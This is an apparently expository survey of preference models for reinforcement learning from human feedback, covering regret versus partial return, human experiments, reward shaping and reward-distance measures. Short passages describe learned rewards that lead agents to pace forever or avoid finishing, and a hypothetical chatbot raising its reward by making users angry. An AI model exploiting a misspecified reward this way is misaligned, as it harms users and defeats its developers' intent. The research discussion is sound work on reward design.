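| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer (the best rival method on average) | 50.1 | 73.5 |
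| PAWS with a simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| The same network with weights for single steps | 40 | 67 |

The last row supports Taranovic and colleagues' explanation of their results, because it changes only how the policy uses the learned advantages. In another test, they trained the advantage function once on 64-step segments and then updated the policy with shorter segments. Success fell from 78.2 percent at 64 steps to 64.3 percent at 8 steps.

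Contrastive Preference Learning does better than imitation with 500 comparisons but not with 50. This is only one test, run by a team proposing a rival method. A program generated the labels from an expert policy's action probabilities, which correspond to advantages in the maximum-entropy framework, so the labels should suit both methods. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning from regret-based labels and does not test whether people's labels are regret-based.

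Taranovic and colleagues also ran a small test in which ten human labellers each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. For opening a door, PAWS with the simple network reached 86 percent success, compared with 77 percent for the best competing method. For pressing a button, the differences between the best methods were within the margin of error.

The method gives every step in a segment the same weight, so in the segment 4, 5, 4 it still penalises the step back to 4 as well as the step away to 5. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. Their data suited equal weighting because each recorded policy was fairly consistent in quality.

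### Adding the end value but not the start value

Judging behaviour by regret requires people to know, at least roughly, what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* argues that people may not know this in a complicated task, and may find it easier to predict how the agent they are watching will continue. Its preference model scores a segment by adding its discounted rewards to an estimate of the future return from its last state and action. The estimate assumes the agent keeps following its current policy, and it may contain a limited error.

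This model restores information about the end of the segment but not about the start. Leaving out the start matters less here than it would in a method that learns rewards. The algorithm makes the actions in a segment more or less probable depending on how the segment compared with another one. The value of the start state doesn't depend on those actions, so its effect on the updates averages out over many segments, as long as the policy stays close to the one that produced the segments. The start value still makes single updates noisier.

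The algorithm cuts the current policy's behaviour into segments, collects several judgements of each pair of segments, and converts the share of votes into an estimated score difference by inverting the logistic function. *SP3O* proves that, with accurate end values, updates from segments point in the same direction as updates from full episodes.

Discounting shrinks errors in the end value more when segments are longer. But a fixed viewing time then covers fewer segments, which makes the average less precise. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the amount of behaviour the evaluator could watch, as expected from this tradeoff.

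The main experiments used three simulated robots to compare *SP3O* with three algorithms that evaluate complete trajectories. *SP3O* was tested with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. In the longest episodes, it did better than all three algorithms on every robot with at least one of these segment lengths. A second experiment trained a language model to produce less toxic text. There, *SP3O* did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. The labels in that experiment came from a program that scored each sentence's toxicity on its own, so they did not include any value for what might follow.

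For the robots, a program calculated the preferences from the real rewards and used the rest of the recorded episode as the end value. It answered each question 50 times. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, this comes to 2,250 pairs per update and more than 11 million answers over a training run, far more than people could give. The experiments show that the algorithm works when the labels follow its preference model, but they include no human judgements, so they don't test whether people look ahead in this way.

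## Choosing a preference model for human judgements

Labels generated by a program show how well an algorithm learns when its preference model is right. To find out which model better describes human preferences, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards of a simple driving task and then asked them to compare segments from it. Because the team knew the rewards, it could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and check which better predicted the participants' answers.

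### The delivery grid

In the task, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock costs another $1, and a coin earns $1, so a coin at best cancels the cost of a move. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Nothing in the task is random.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They read that the aim was to make as much money as possible, practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, and then drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The team left out the "can't tell" answers.

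The team excluded 58 of the 143 participants because they scored too low on a survey about the rules. It excluded another 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

The team chose the pairs from nearly 30 million possible ones, aiming for a wide range of differences in partial return and in the change in state value, V*(end) − V*(start). It also deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret favour different segments.

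### How well each model predicted the choices

If people judge only by partial return, the change in state value should make no difference once the gap between the two sums is fixed. Knox and colleagues tested this separately on pairs in which the first segment earned $1 less than the second and pairs in which it earned $2 less, the only gaps with enough informative pairs for a test. In both groups, people chose the first segment more often when its change in state value was more favourable. The Spearman rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.3 or more, and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

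The team then compared the models' cross-entropy losses using 10-fold cross-validation. Each model used the taught rewards, multiplied by a factor fitted to the training folds. Another model had separate free weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value. The table gives its average weights, scaled so that the largest is 1.

| Model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Test loss | e^−loss |
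|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 | 0.538 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 | 0.564 |
| Free weights | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.548 | 0.578 |

The last column shows roughly the average probability that the model assigned to the answer people chose. Partial return improves on chance by about half as much as the free-weight model does, and regret by about five sixths as much.

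None of the models predicts single answers well. One reason is that a "same" answer counts as half a preference for each segment, so the loss on that answer is at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts. The team allowed for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues do, and fitted their share to the data, but this didn't lower any of the losses.

### What half weight on the start means

The free weights are closer to those of regret than those of partial return. They differ from those of regret mainly in the start value, which counts about half as much as it does in regret. Knox and colleagues conclude that people considered how well the van could have done from its start, but gave this less weight than the money earned on the way and the prospects at the end.

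The earlier corridor example shows the effect. It compared the optimal walk from cell 6 to cell 4 with the wasteful walk from cell 2 to cell 3 and back. The optimal walk is better by 2 if the start value counts in full and worse by 2 if it doesn't count at all. With the fitted weights, the optimal walk scores −2.58 and the wasteful walk −2.82, so the optimal walk is better by only 0.24. A person with these weights would be almost indifferent between good behaviour from a bad position and wasteful behaviour from a good one.

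The half weight may not describe any single person. If some people subtract the start value in full and others ignore it, fitting one model to all their answers will give a weight in between. People may also try to subtract the full value but misjudge it, and these random errors would make the fitted weight smaller. The pooled answers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The unequal weights also limit what shaping can explain. The free-weight score can be split into two parts:

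R + 0.94V\*(end) − 0.53V\*(start) = {R + 0.53[V\*(end) − V\*(start)]} + 0.41V\*(end)

The part in braces is the partial return after shaping with 0.53V\*. The remaining 0.41V\*(end) can't come from shaping, because shaping without discounting gives the start and end potentials equal weights with opposite signs. If the weights are accurate, no reward representation would make the partial-return model fit these choices exactly. Knox and colleagues give no margin of error for the weights, so it is hard to judge how firm this conclusion is.

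### A comparison that depends on the taught reward

Regret's lower loss doesn't prove that people compare decisions with optimal ones instead of adding up rewards. The delivery task is deterministic, so partial return computed on the V\*-shaped reward is exactly the negated regret and would also have a loss of 0.573.

The study is therefore evidence against people adding up the dollars they were taught about. They may still use the dollars to judge how much progress each move makes, and add that up instead. Regret and summed progress both require people to judge how good a state is, so both are consistent with the finding that state values affect choices.

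### Rewards learned from the human preferences

Knox and colleagues next hid the rewards from the algorithm and had it learn them from the preferences. They split the preferences into equal parts, using from 1 to 100 parts, then learned a reward function from each part and calculated the best policy for that function. They measured each policy's return under the true rewards, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

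With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to scores above 0.9, though the regret model's score was usually slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model's score passed 0.9 more often. The difference in scores was significant at the 5 percent level for all but the smallest of the five dataset sizes tested.

The partial-return model needed two more types of segment pair to do this well. After the first stage of data collection, which supplied 1,437 of the preferences, its learned rewards always led to worse driving than random moves. The second stage added pairs in which only one segment reached a terminal state and pairs in which both did, but at different times. With only the first-stage data, the partial-return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999. Removing just the pairs with segments that ended early gave the same two scores. Those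 pairs help determine the constant part of the reward per step, which comparisons between segments of equal length leave undetermined.

The algorithm also could do little to compensate for a wrong preference model, because it learned only a weighted sum of six features of a move. Such a sum can't express a V\*-shaped reward that depends on the van's position. A more flexible reward function could have included a reward for progress, which would have let the partial-return model account for people's interest in the end state.

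In another test, the team used the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true rewards. The two models did about equally well at four of the seven data sizes, and the regret model did better at the other three. At two of those, the partial-return model missed the 0.9 mark about twice as often.

The expected-return model adds the end value to the partial return but ignores the start value. The appendix that introduces it prints the formula as −(R + V\*(end)), but the minus sign must be a mistake, because the model would then predict that people prefer the segment with the worse prospects. The text describes the formula without the minus sign. At every data size, the regret model reached near-optimal driving at least as often as the expected-return model. The regret model also did at least as well as the free-weight model, which had predicted people's choices better, so better predictions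 of choices don't always lead to better learned rewards.

### How far the results reach

The team used one small map and gave the algorithm the features that could matter. The losses also depend on which pairs people saw. The team favoured pairs on which the models disagree, so the difference in loss might be smaller in an ordinary dataset.

The exclusions removed 65 percent of the participants and may have favoured the regret model. Two of the seven survey questions were about whether hitting a roadblock or entering the brick area could ever be a good choice. The correct answer was yes, because a costly move can be part of the best route. People who see this are probably more likely to consider what happens after a segment ends.

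The teaching may have had a similar effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes a later experiment that followed the 2022 teaching procedure. Its participants practised with a screen that showed the van's "opportunity cost", which is its regret. If the 2022 participants saw the same display, it could have encouraged them to judge by regret.

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones. Knox and colleagues' task was unfavourable to this assumption, because they designed the grid so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is hard to find. The regret model still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

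### Changing how people judge

A designer can try to make people fit the preference model instead of looking for the model that fits people best. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments that try this. In each one, every group was taught the same rewards, and only the display, the training or the question differed. The table compares each group with a control group. Rewards learned from a group's answers count as better if they led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

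| Change | Target model | People in target and control groups | Shift towards the target | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Scores on screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
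| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Small, not significant | Better |
| New question, random task | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | Small, not significant | Better |
| New question, random task | Regret | 10 and 10 | Small, not significant | Mixed |

In the first experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices became more consistent with it. This method only works if the designer already knows the rewards and so has no need to learn them. The team therefore presents it as a proof of concept.

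In the training experiment, people learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V\*(end). The two segments in each pair had the same start, so the second score ranks them exactly as regret does. After practising with feedback, people chose the path with the higher score of the type they had learned. The result mainly shows that people can follow either rule when asked to. Training in partial return still led to worse learned rewards, which the team attributes to constant rewards being hard to determine with the model.

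The next group had the same training but then judged a new game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the rewards are different. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at calculating their score, so the team suspects they were tired.

Regret training also had less room to have an effect. In the new game, regret fitted the control group's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained in partial return. The control group had seen only the score so far while practising, so a display of opportunity cost can't explain their fit to regret. But because each pair shared a start, the expected-return model fits the result just as well as regret does.

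Changing only the question had weaker effects. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved them only slightly towards regret.

The last experiment added tunnels that take the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. Change in expected return is the sum of V\*-shaped rewards, so it includes the luck of where the van ends up, as in the earlier gamble, while regret depends only on the decision to enter the tunnel.

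The team asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgement by change in expected return. The shift towards that model was not significant, but the question produced a significant shift towards regret, which the team had not intended. Designers therefore can't assume that a question has the effect its wording suggests.

These experiments are small, and their significance tests compare individual answers. Most people gave about 50 answers, so a few people with unusual habits could affect the result for a group of ten. The team excluded 33 of 60 people in the first experiment on question wording. In the first training experiment, it excluded 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

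The results matter when inferring potentials from human choices. Two groups that have learned the same rewards can give different preferences because one judges by partial return and the other by regret. An algorithm that assumes partial return and can learn a separate reward for every move would attribute the difference to shaping.

### Values that come from the viewer's beliefs

The regret model uses V\*, the true optimal value, and so assumes that the viewer knows how the task works. In Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, the end value is whatever the viewer expects to happen next:

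score = R + V(end)

If V is zero everywhere, the score is the partial return, so the partial-return model is a special case. If V equals V\*, the score is the one used in the expected-return model.

Marklund and Van Roy derive this score from two assumptions. The first is that a person's goal is a ranking of lotteries over endless courses of events, and that some reward function reproduces this ranking. The second is that the person has a fixed belief about how the agent will act and how the environment will respond after a segment ends. The person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that they believe follows from it. This belief may be wrong, but it must imply that no segment affects how often each state occurs in the long run.

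Given these assumptions, they prove that some reward function and value function together reproduce all of the person's choices between segments, and that in any such pair, the reward function expresses the person's real goal. The value function captures the person's mistaken beliefs, so these don't distort the learned reward.

This separation is possible because the value function counts only at the end of a segment, while a reward also counts in the middle. The person who wrongly believes that cell 6 of the corridor has a door to the goal prefers the walk from cell 4 to cell 6 over the walk from cell 4 to cell 2, which could mean that cell 6 has a reward of its own. But they are indifferent between two segments that start at cell 5, one that goes to cell 6 and back and one that goes to cell 4 and back. If cell 6 had a reward of its own, they would prefer the first. Their preference for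 the walk to cell 6 therefore comes from what they expect after cell 6.

An algorithm that assumes people choose based on advantages does not model false beliefs separately. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. The algorithm assumes that the person knows the real layout, so it infers a large reward at the left edge.

Assuming advantages can also cause errors when people judge by partial return. Suppose cell 5 of the corridor contains a coin that never runs out, so that a step into it earns a reward of 0 instead of −1. A function fitted to people's choices will correctly give the step from cell 4 to cell 5 a reward of 0 and the step from cell 4 to cell 3 a reward of −1. But if the algorithm treats these rewards as advantages, the agent will take the step with the higher score in each cell. From cell 4 it will go to the coin and then move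 between cells 4, 5 and 6 forever, although the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal. The bootstrapped model would avoid this error by fitting the same rewards with a value function of zero and then planning ahead.

Shaping has a different effect when the value function is free. Without discounting, if shaping with a potential Φ changes the reward and V falls by Φ, the score becomes

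R + Φ(end) − Φ(start) + V(end) − Φ(end) = R + V(end) − Φ(start)

The end potential cancels within each segment. If both segments start in the same state, the start potential also cancels in the comparison, so the choices contain no information about Φ. The algorithm may then learn a shaped reward, but this has the same optimal policies as the original reward. If the segments start in different states, the choices can reveal Φ.

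The same calculation shows that the bootstrapped model can reproduce the best-fitting score from the delivery grid if its reward is the taught reward shaped with 0.53V\* and its value function is 0.41V\*. Neither partial return nor regret can reproduce that score exactly.

### What speaks for each model

Partial return is the easiest model to use because it requires no planning while the algorithm learns, and people can apply it to an unfamiliar task after some training. Its disadvantage relative to regret may shrink as segments get longer. In simulated grids where each model learned from its own noiseless labels, Knox and colleagues found that regret did better with short segments, but the two models performed about equally with segments of 20 steps. Wrongly assuming partial return may also do less damage than wrongly assuming regret. When the team swapped the labels, the partial-return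 model learned better from regret labels than the regret model did from partial-return labels.

The regret model comes closer to how people judge without special instructions. After being trained in either regret or partial return, people rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better. The averages were 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, and 6.6 and 4.8 in the experiment with the new game. Regret also handles risk better in simulations. On ten grids where a gamble gained 1,000 or lost 50, the regret model learned near-optimal behaviour every time and the partial-return model never did. However, the regret model needs estimates of optimal values and more computing time, and Knox and colleagues found its training unstable.

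Change in expected return suits tasks with random outcomes when people judge those outcomes, including luck. It can complement regret, which suits judgements of decisions. In a lottery, for example, outcome judgements show that winning is better than losing, while decision judgements show whether buying the ticket was sensible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting both kinds of judgement, though it uses partial return as the outcome measure.

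Bootstrapped return is the safest choice when viewers may misunderstand the task, since it doesn't treat their false beliefs as goals. However, it lacks human evidence. Marklund and Van Roy tested it on simulated choices, and it was left for future work in the influence experiments. A human test against regret would need pairs with different start states, since the value of the start state otherwise cancels.

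## Training a policy on a learned reward that may already be shaped

Most developers still use the partial-return model, although regret described people's choices better on the delivery grid. If the people whose preferences make up a dataset judged by regret, the algorithm learns a function that looks like a reward but is closer to the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a developer trains a policy on that function.

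### What the algorithm learns when people judge by regret

Whichever model the developer assumes, the algorithm fits a function whose sums over segments explain people's choices. If those choices follow regret and the function is flexible enough to express A*, the result is an estimate of A*. The weighted sum of six features used on the delivery grid could not express A*.

A developer can have a greedy agent take the action with the highest estimate in each state, or can use the estimate as a reward and train an agent to maximise total reward over the episode. Users of the partial-return model intend the second use.

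### Why the exact advantage works as a reward

If the estimate of A* is perfect, the highest reward available in every state is 0, so the best possible return from every state is also 0. An action's value therefore equals its immediate reward, A*(s, a), and the best actions are those with A* = 0, as in the original task.

With A* as the reward, the agent can train with any γ, because the discount factor only multiplies the value of the next state, which is 0. With the original reward, an agent with γ = 0 in the corridor gets −1 in both directions and has no reason to choose either. With A*, it gets 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

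This proof assumes that an agent is optimal in the original task if it always takes actions with A* = 0. This assumption can fail if the task has no discounting. If the corridor gave 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, every action would have A* = 0, so an agent could meet this condition by pacing forever. The usual reward of −1 per step rules this out.

Learning is fast because the agent can tell which action is best from the immediate reward, without having to discover distant consequences. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 grid tasks with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience. The agent learned fastest with the exact A* as its reward, more slowly with an estimate of it from 100,000 noiseless regret labels, and slowest with the true reward.

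The test favoured the advantage in two ways. The team tuned the algorithm's settings on ten learned advantage functions and initialised all action values to 0, which is already correct for every optimal action when A* is the reward. The greedy agent still did better than all three, since it needs no reinforcement learning. If the labels follow regret, there is therefore no need to train a policy on the estimate.

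### How errors in the estimate change the best policy

An estimate from limited data can rank the wrong action highest in some state. The greedy agent will then choose that action, and the trained agent may too. The estimates can also all be off by the same amount, because the highest estimate in each state should be 0, but comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine a constant added to every step. This second error affects only the trained agent.

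Suppose the estimate in the corridor is A* plus 1.5. A step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The greedy agent still walks to the goal, because the estimate ranks the actions correctly. The trained agent gains 1 each time it steps away and back, so it paces forever. If the constant were 0.5, the same two steps would lose 1, and the trained agent would walk to the goal.

A developer could subtract each state's highest estimate from all the estimates for that state, so that the best action always has a reward of 0. When Knox and colleagues did this on 90 small grids, the greedy and trained agents performed identically. They still advise against it, because the labels might follow partial return. If they did in the corridor, the algorithm would have learned −1 for every step, and the subtraction would turn every reward into 0, leaving the agent no reason to reach the goal.

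### Segments that continue after the end of an episode

A milder remedy is to include segments that reach a terminal state early and stay there with zero reward. For example, someone who judges by regret is indifferent between the segments 1, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 0. If the estimate is A* plus a constant k, the sums for these segments are k and 2k. They must be equal, so k must be 0. Segments that end early also helped the partial-return model on the delivery grid.

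Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on 30 random grids. A program compared pairs of three-step segments with random starts and actions, and always labeled the one with lower regret as preferred. One version of each dataset included the waiting steps. For the other, the team replaced any segment that ended early with a newly drawn one.

The trained agent did badly without the waiting steps, but leaving them out hardly affected the greedy agent. The main text and an appendix both report a significant improvement for the trained agent, while the caption of the results plot reports it for the greedy one, so the caption probably has the two names swapped. If so, the waiting steps significantly improved the trained agent for every dataset larger than 300 comparisons. They also moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

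The published version of the paper therefore narrows its claim. When episodes vary in length, mistaking the advantage for a reward works only if the developer collects data in this way, and few developers do.

### Loops and the decision to finish

The remaining errors can still determine whether the trained agent ever finishes. In an undiscounted, deterministic task, a loop is any segment that ends in the state where it started. If some loop has a positive sum under the learned reward, the agent can repeat it forever for an unlimited return, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative sum, continuing forever would lower the return without limit, so the agent finishes.

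Knox and colleagues used this to predict which agent would do better. In tasks where the best policy is to finish, the greedy agent should do at least as well as the trained one if the largest loop sum is positive, and no better if it is negative. Both predictions reverse in tasks where the best policy is to continue forever. The paper's table of predictions lists the opposite agent in all four cases, which contradicts the reasoning in the text and is presumably a mistake.

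They checked the prediction in 1,080 runs, covering 90 grids of at most ten cells, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise. The two agents performed equally in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs with a difference, 73 matched the prediction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. The hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so this is weaker confirmation than a test on new tasks would be.

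A loop's sum also helps distinguish errors from shaping, because shaping adds nothing to it when there is no discounting. A trip out and back in the corridor therefore sums to −2 under the true reward, A* and every other shaped version. The estimate that gave +1 for this trip can't be a shaped version of the true reward, even after rescaling by a positive number. A developer who knows that the agent should finish can look for such errors by checking for loops with positive sums, without knowing any potentials.

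With discounting, this check can give false alarms. At γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every cell except the goal adds 3.8 to the trip out and back, which raises its discounted sum from −1.9 to 1.9. Finishing is still the best policy, because the potential adds 20 to the reward for entering the goal.

Knox and colleagues don't know what makes the largest loop sum positive or negative in a given dataset. They warn against concluding that the partial-return model is safe, because even with the waiting steps "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced". On their small grids, performance differed in only 7 percent of the runs, but an agent that never finishes can fail completely.

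### Chatbot training as advantage learning

The same confusion may explain a puzzling choice by the developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. They fitted a function to comparisons of single replies, called it a reward, and trained their models to maximise it for one reply at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0, so nothing later in the conversation counts. The comparisons give no basis for this or any other γ, because a one-step segment has no later reward to discount.

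If people judge replies by regret, the learned function estimates A*, and picking the reply with the highest value is right for any γ. The developers can keep the same program and change only their explanation of why it works. They could then also extend the method to comparisons of several turns and still choose each reply greedily.

The two readings lead to different algorithms if a developer wants a reward that can be summed over a whole conversation. Comparing replies to the same prompt doesn't determine how much the learned function adds to every reply to that prompt. Suppose it adds 5 to every reply to an angry message. This has no effect if the model maximises one reply at a time, but a model that maximises the total could raise it by making users angry. Knox and colleagues would instead learn a reward from the regret model.

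We can't tell from the success of chatbots which interpretation is correct, because both describe the same training procedure. People may also compare written replies differently from how they compare driving on a grid.

### Swapping the controls

A learned advantage can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose the goal is at the left end of the corridor and the agent has two buttons, left and right. In cell 6, the right button leaves the agent where it is, for the usual reward of −1. After training, someone swaps the two buttons.

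A developer could have written the shaped reward either as −1 + V*(next) − V*(current), a function of the current cell and the next cell, or as A*, a function of the current cell and the button. Before the swap, both give the same number for every possible step, so they fit all comparisons equally well. The table shows their values in cell 4 after the swap.

| Button | Next cell after the swap | True reward | Shaped reward of the move | A* of the button |
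|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Right | 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

An agent that retrains on the shaped reward learns to press right and reaches the goal. An agent that retrains on A* learns to press left. It walks to cell 6 and keeps pressing left against the wall, receiving a reward of 0 each time. The greedy agent does the same without retraining.

A* fails because it includes the old effect of each button. The shaped reward doesn't have this problem, because the policy-invariance theorem holds for any transitions, even if V* is no longer the optimal value. For example, if cell 6 gains a door to the goal, shaping adds 5 to the total reward of both routes from cell 5, so the route through the door is still better. This assumes that the learned function gives the right reward for the step through the door, which the training data didn't include.

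### Why accuracy on new comparisons can mislead

Developers often evaluate a learned reward by how well it predicts comparisons they held back from training. Shaping can change this score without changing the best policy. In the corridor, suppose people choose the segment from cell 5 to cell 3 over its reverse 88 percent of the time. The reward with Φ = V* agrees with 88 percent of their answers and the reward with Φ = −V* with 12 percent, but both lead the agent straight to the goal.

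A constant bonus per step can stop the agent from finishing, but it leaves the score unchanged if all segments have equal length and stay outside the goal. Comparing segments that share both endpoints prevents shaping from affecting the score, but it doesn't detect the bonus either.

Comparing the returns of whole episodes has a similar problem. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly the returns under two rewards correlate in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Shaping has no effect on this correlation if all episodes share the same start and end, but it can give the correlation almost any value if there are several possible starts. On a simple task of moving along a line, this method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

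*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score based on how a reward orders trajectories, and argues that potential-based shaping shouldn't change such a score. It proves that shaping preserves the order of infinite trajectories with the same distribution of starting states.

### Removing shaping before measuring the distance

Gleave and colleagues avoid the problem with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the shaping from each reward before comparing them. It replaces the reward of every transition with

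R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (overall average reward)

EPIC computes the averages over actions and next states drawn from chosen distributions, whether or not the agent could make those transitions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for the transition from s to s′ and the average reward from s by the same amount. EPIC subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

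This example uses the step from cell 4 to cell 3, without discounting and with every cell equally likely as the next one. Before shaping, the reward is −1 for leaving any cell except the goal and 0 at the goal. The potential is again cV*, and shaping also applies to impossible jumps.

| Part of the calculation | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the step | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average reward from cell 3 (added) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
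| Average reward from cell 4 (subtracted) | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Overall average (subtracted) | −0.857 | −0.857 | −0.857 |
| Result | −0.143 | −0.143 | −0.143 |

The results agree for every other transition too. Arriving at the goal always gives 0.857, and arriving anywhere else gives −0.143.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

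Whether EPIC detects a bias against finishing depends on how the developer treats the terminal state. If the developer adds 2 to the reward for every step outside the goal and leaves the rewards at the goal at 0, the adjusted reward is the exact negative of the original and the distance between them is 1. If the developer also adds 2 at the goal, the distance is 0. But an agent whose episodes stop at the goal never receives that extra reward, so it would still pace forever despite the distance of 0.

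The main experiment used a maze in which an agent must get around a wall. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the training data. Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each learned reward's distance from the true reward on two samples of transitions, one from random behaviour and one from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. It also gives the new policies' returns under the true reward.

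| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
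| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance from the true reward also led to good returns, even in the changed maze. The team designed the last reward to make EPIC fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which a random agent rarely visits, so EPIC detected the difference only with the mixed sample. A low distance is therefore informative only about the transitions in the sample.

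Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and is lower when the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies use.

### Shaping as a gradient

EPIC's averages include rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 5 to cell 1. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage because such transitions may be possible in another environment. But a learned reward function may return arbitrary values for transitions that were not in its training data, and Jenner and colleagues object that these values can make the EPIC distance unreasonably large.

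An alternative is to treat the task as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. The gradient of a potential Φ assigns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the arrow from s to s′, so shaping adds a gradient to the reward. Tools from calculus can separate gradients from other changes to the reward.

One of these tools is the curl, which compares the discounted sums along two two-step routes with the same start and end. A gradient has equal sums along both routes, so its curl is zero. To compare two learned rewards, a developer can subtract one from the other and calculate the curl of the difference. If one reward includes an extra 0.5 for entering cell 5, the difference has sums along the routes 4, 3, 4 and 4, 5, 4 that are 0.5 apart, so the two rewards differ by more than shaping.

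If any two steps from the same state can lead on to a common next state, a curl of zero everywhere proves that the difference is only shaping. The corridor fails this condition near the goal, because an agent that has finished can't return. A constant bonus on every step outside the goal has zero curl in the corridor but isn't shaping, so the test misses the error that keeps an agent from finishing.

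Jenner and colleagues also use the divergence. A state's divergence is the weighted sum of the rewards on its outgoing arrows minus γ times the weighted sum on its incoming arrows. Among all rewards that differ from one another only by shaping, exactly one has zero divergence at every state, and it also has the lowest weighted sum of squares. In the undiscounted corridor with equal weights, this reward is 0 for the step into the goal and −1 for every other step, whichever version the calculation starts from. Two developers could compare their learned rewards in this form without using any impossible transitions.

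### Distances that take the task's transitions into account

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes a further difference between rewards that doesn't affect how they rank policies in a given task. If an action has several possible outcomes, moving reward between them leaves policies' expected returns unchanged as long as the action's average reward stays the same. A 50/50 gamble between 11 and −10 then counts the same as a certain reward of 0.5.

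One of their methods replaces the reward of each action with

average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

V^π is the value of states under a fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. The result is the advantage of the action relative to that policy. It is the same for every shaped version of a reward, for the same reason as the optimal advantage, but the developer can compute it without finding the optimal policy. The method then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

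The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that no other measure with both limits can be substantially better. Their standard version runs from 0 to 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart on this scale, so a distance of 0.5 indicates unrelated rewards.

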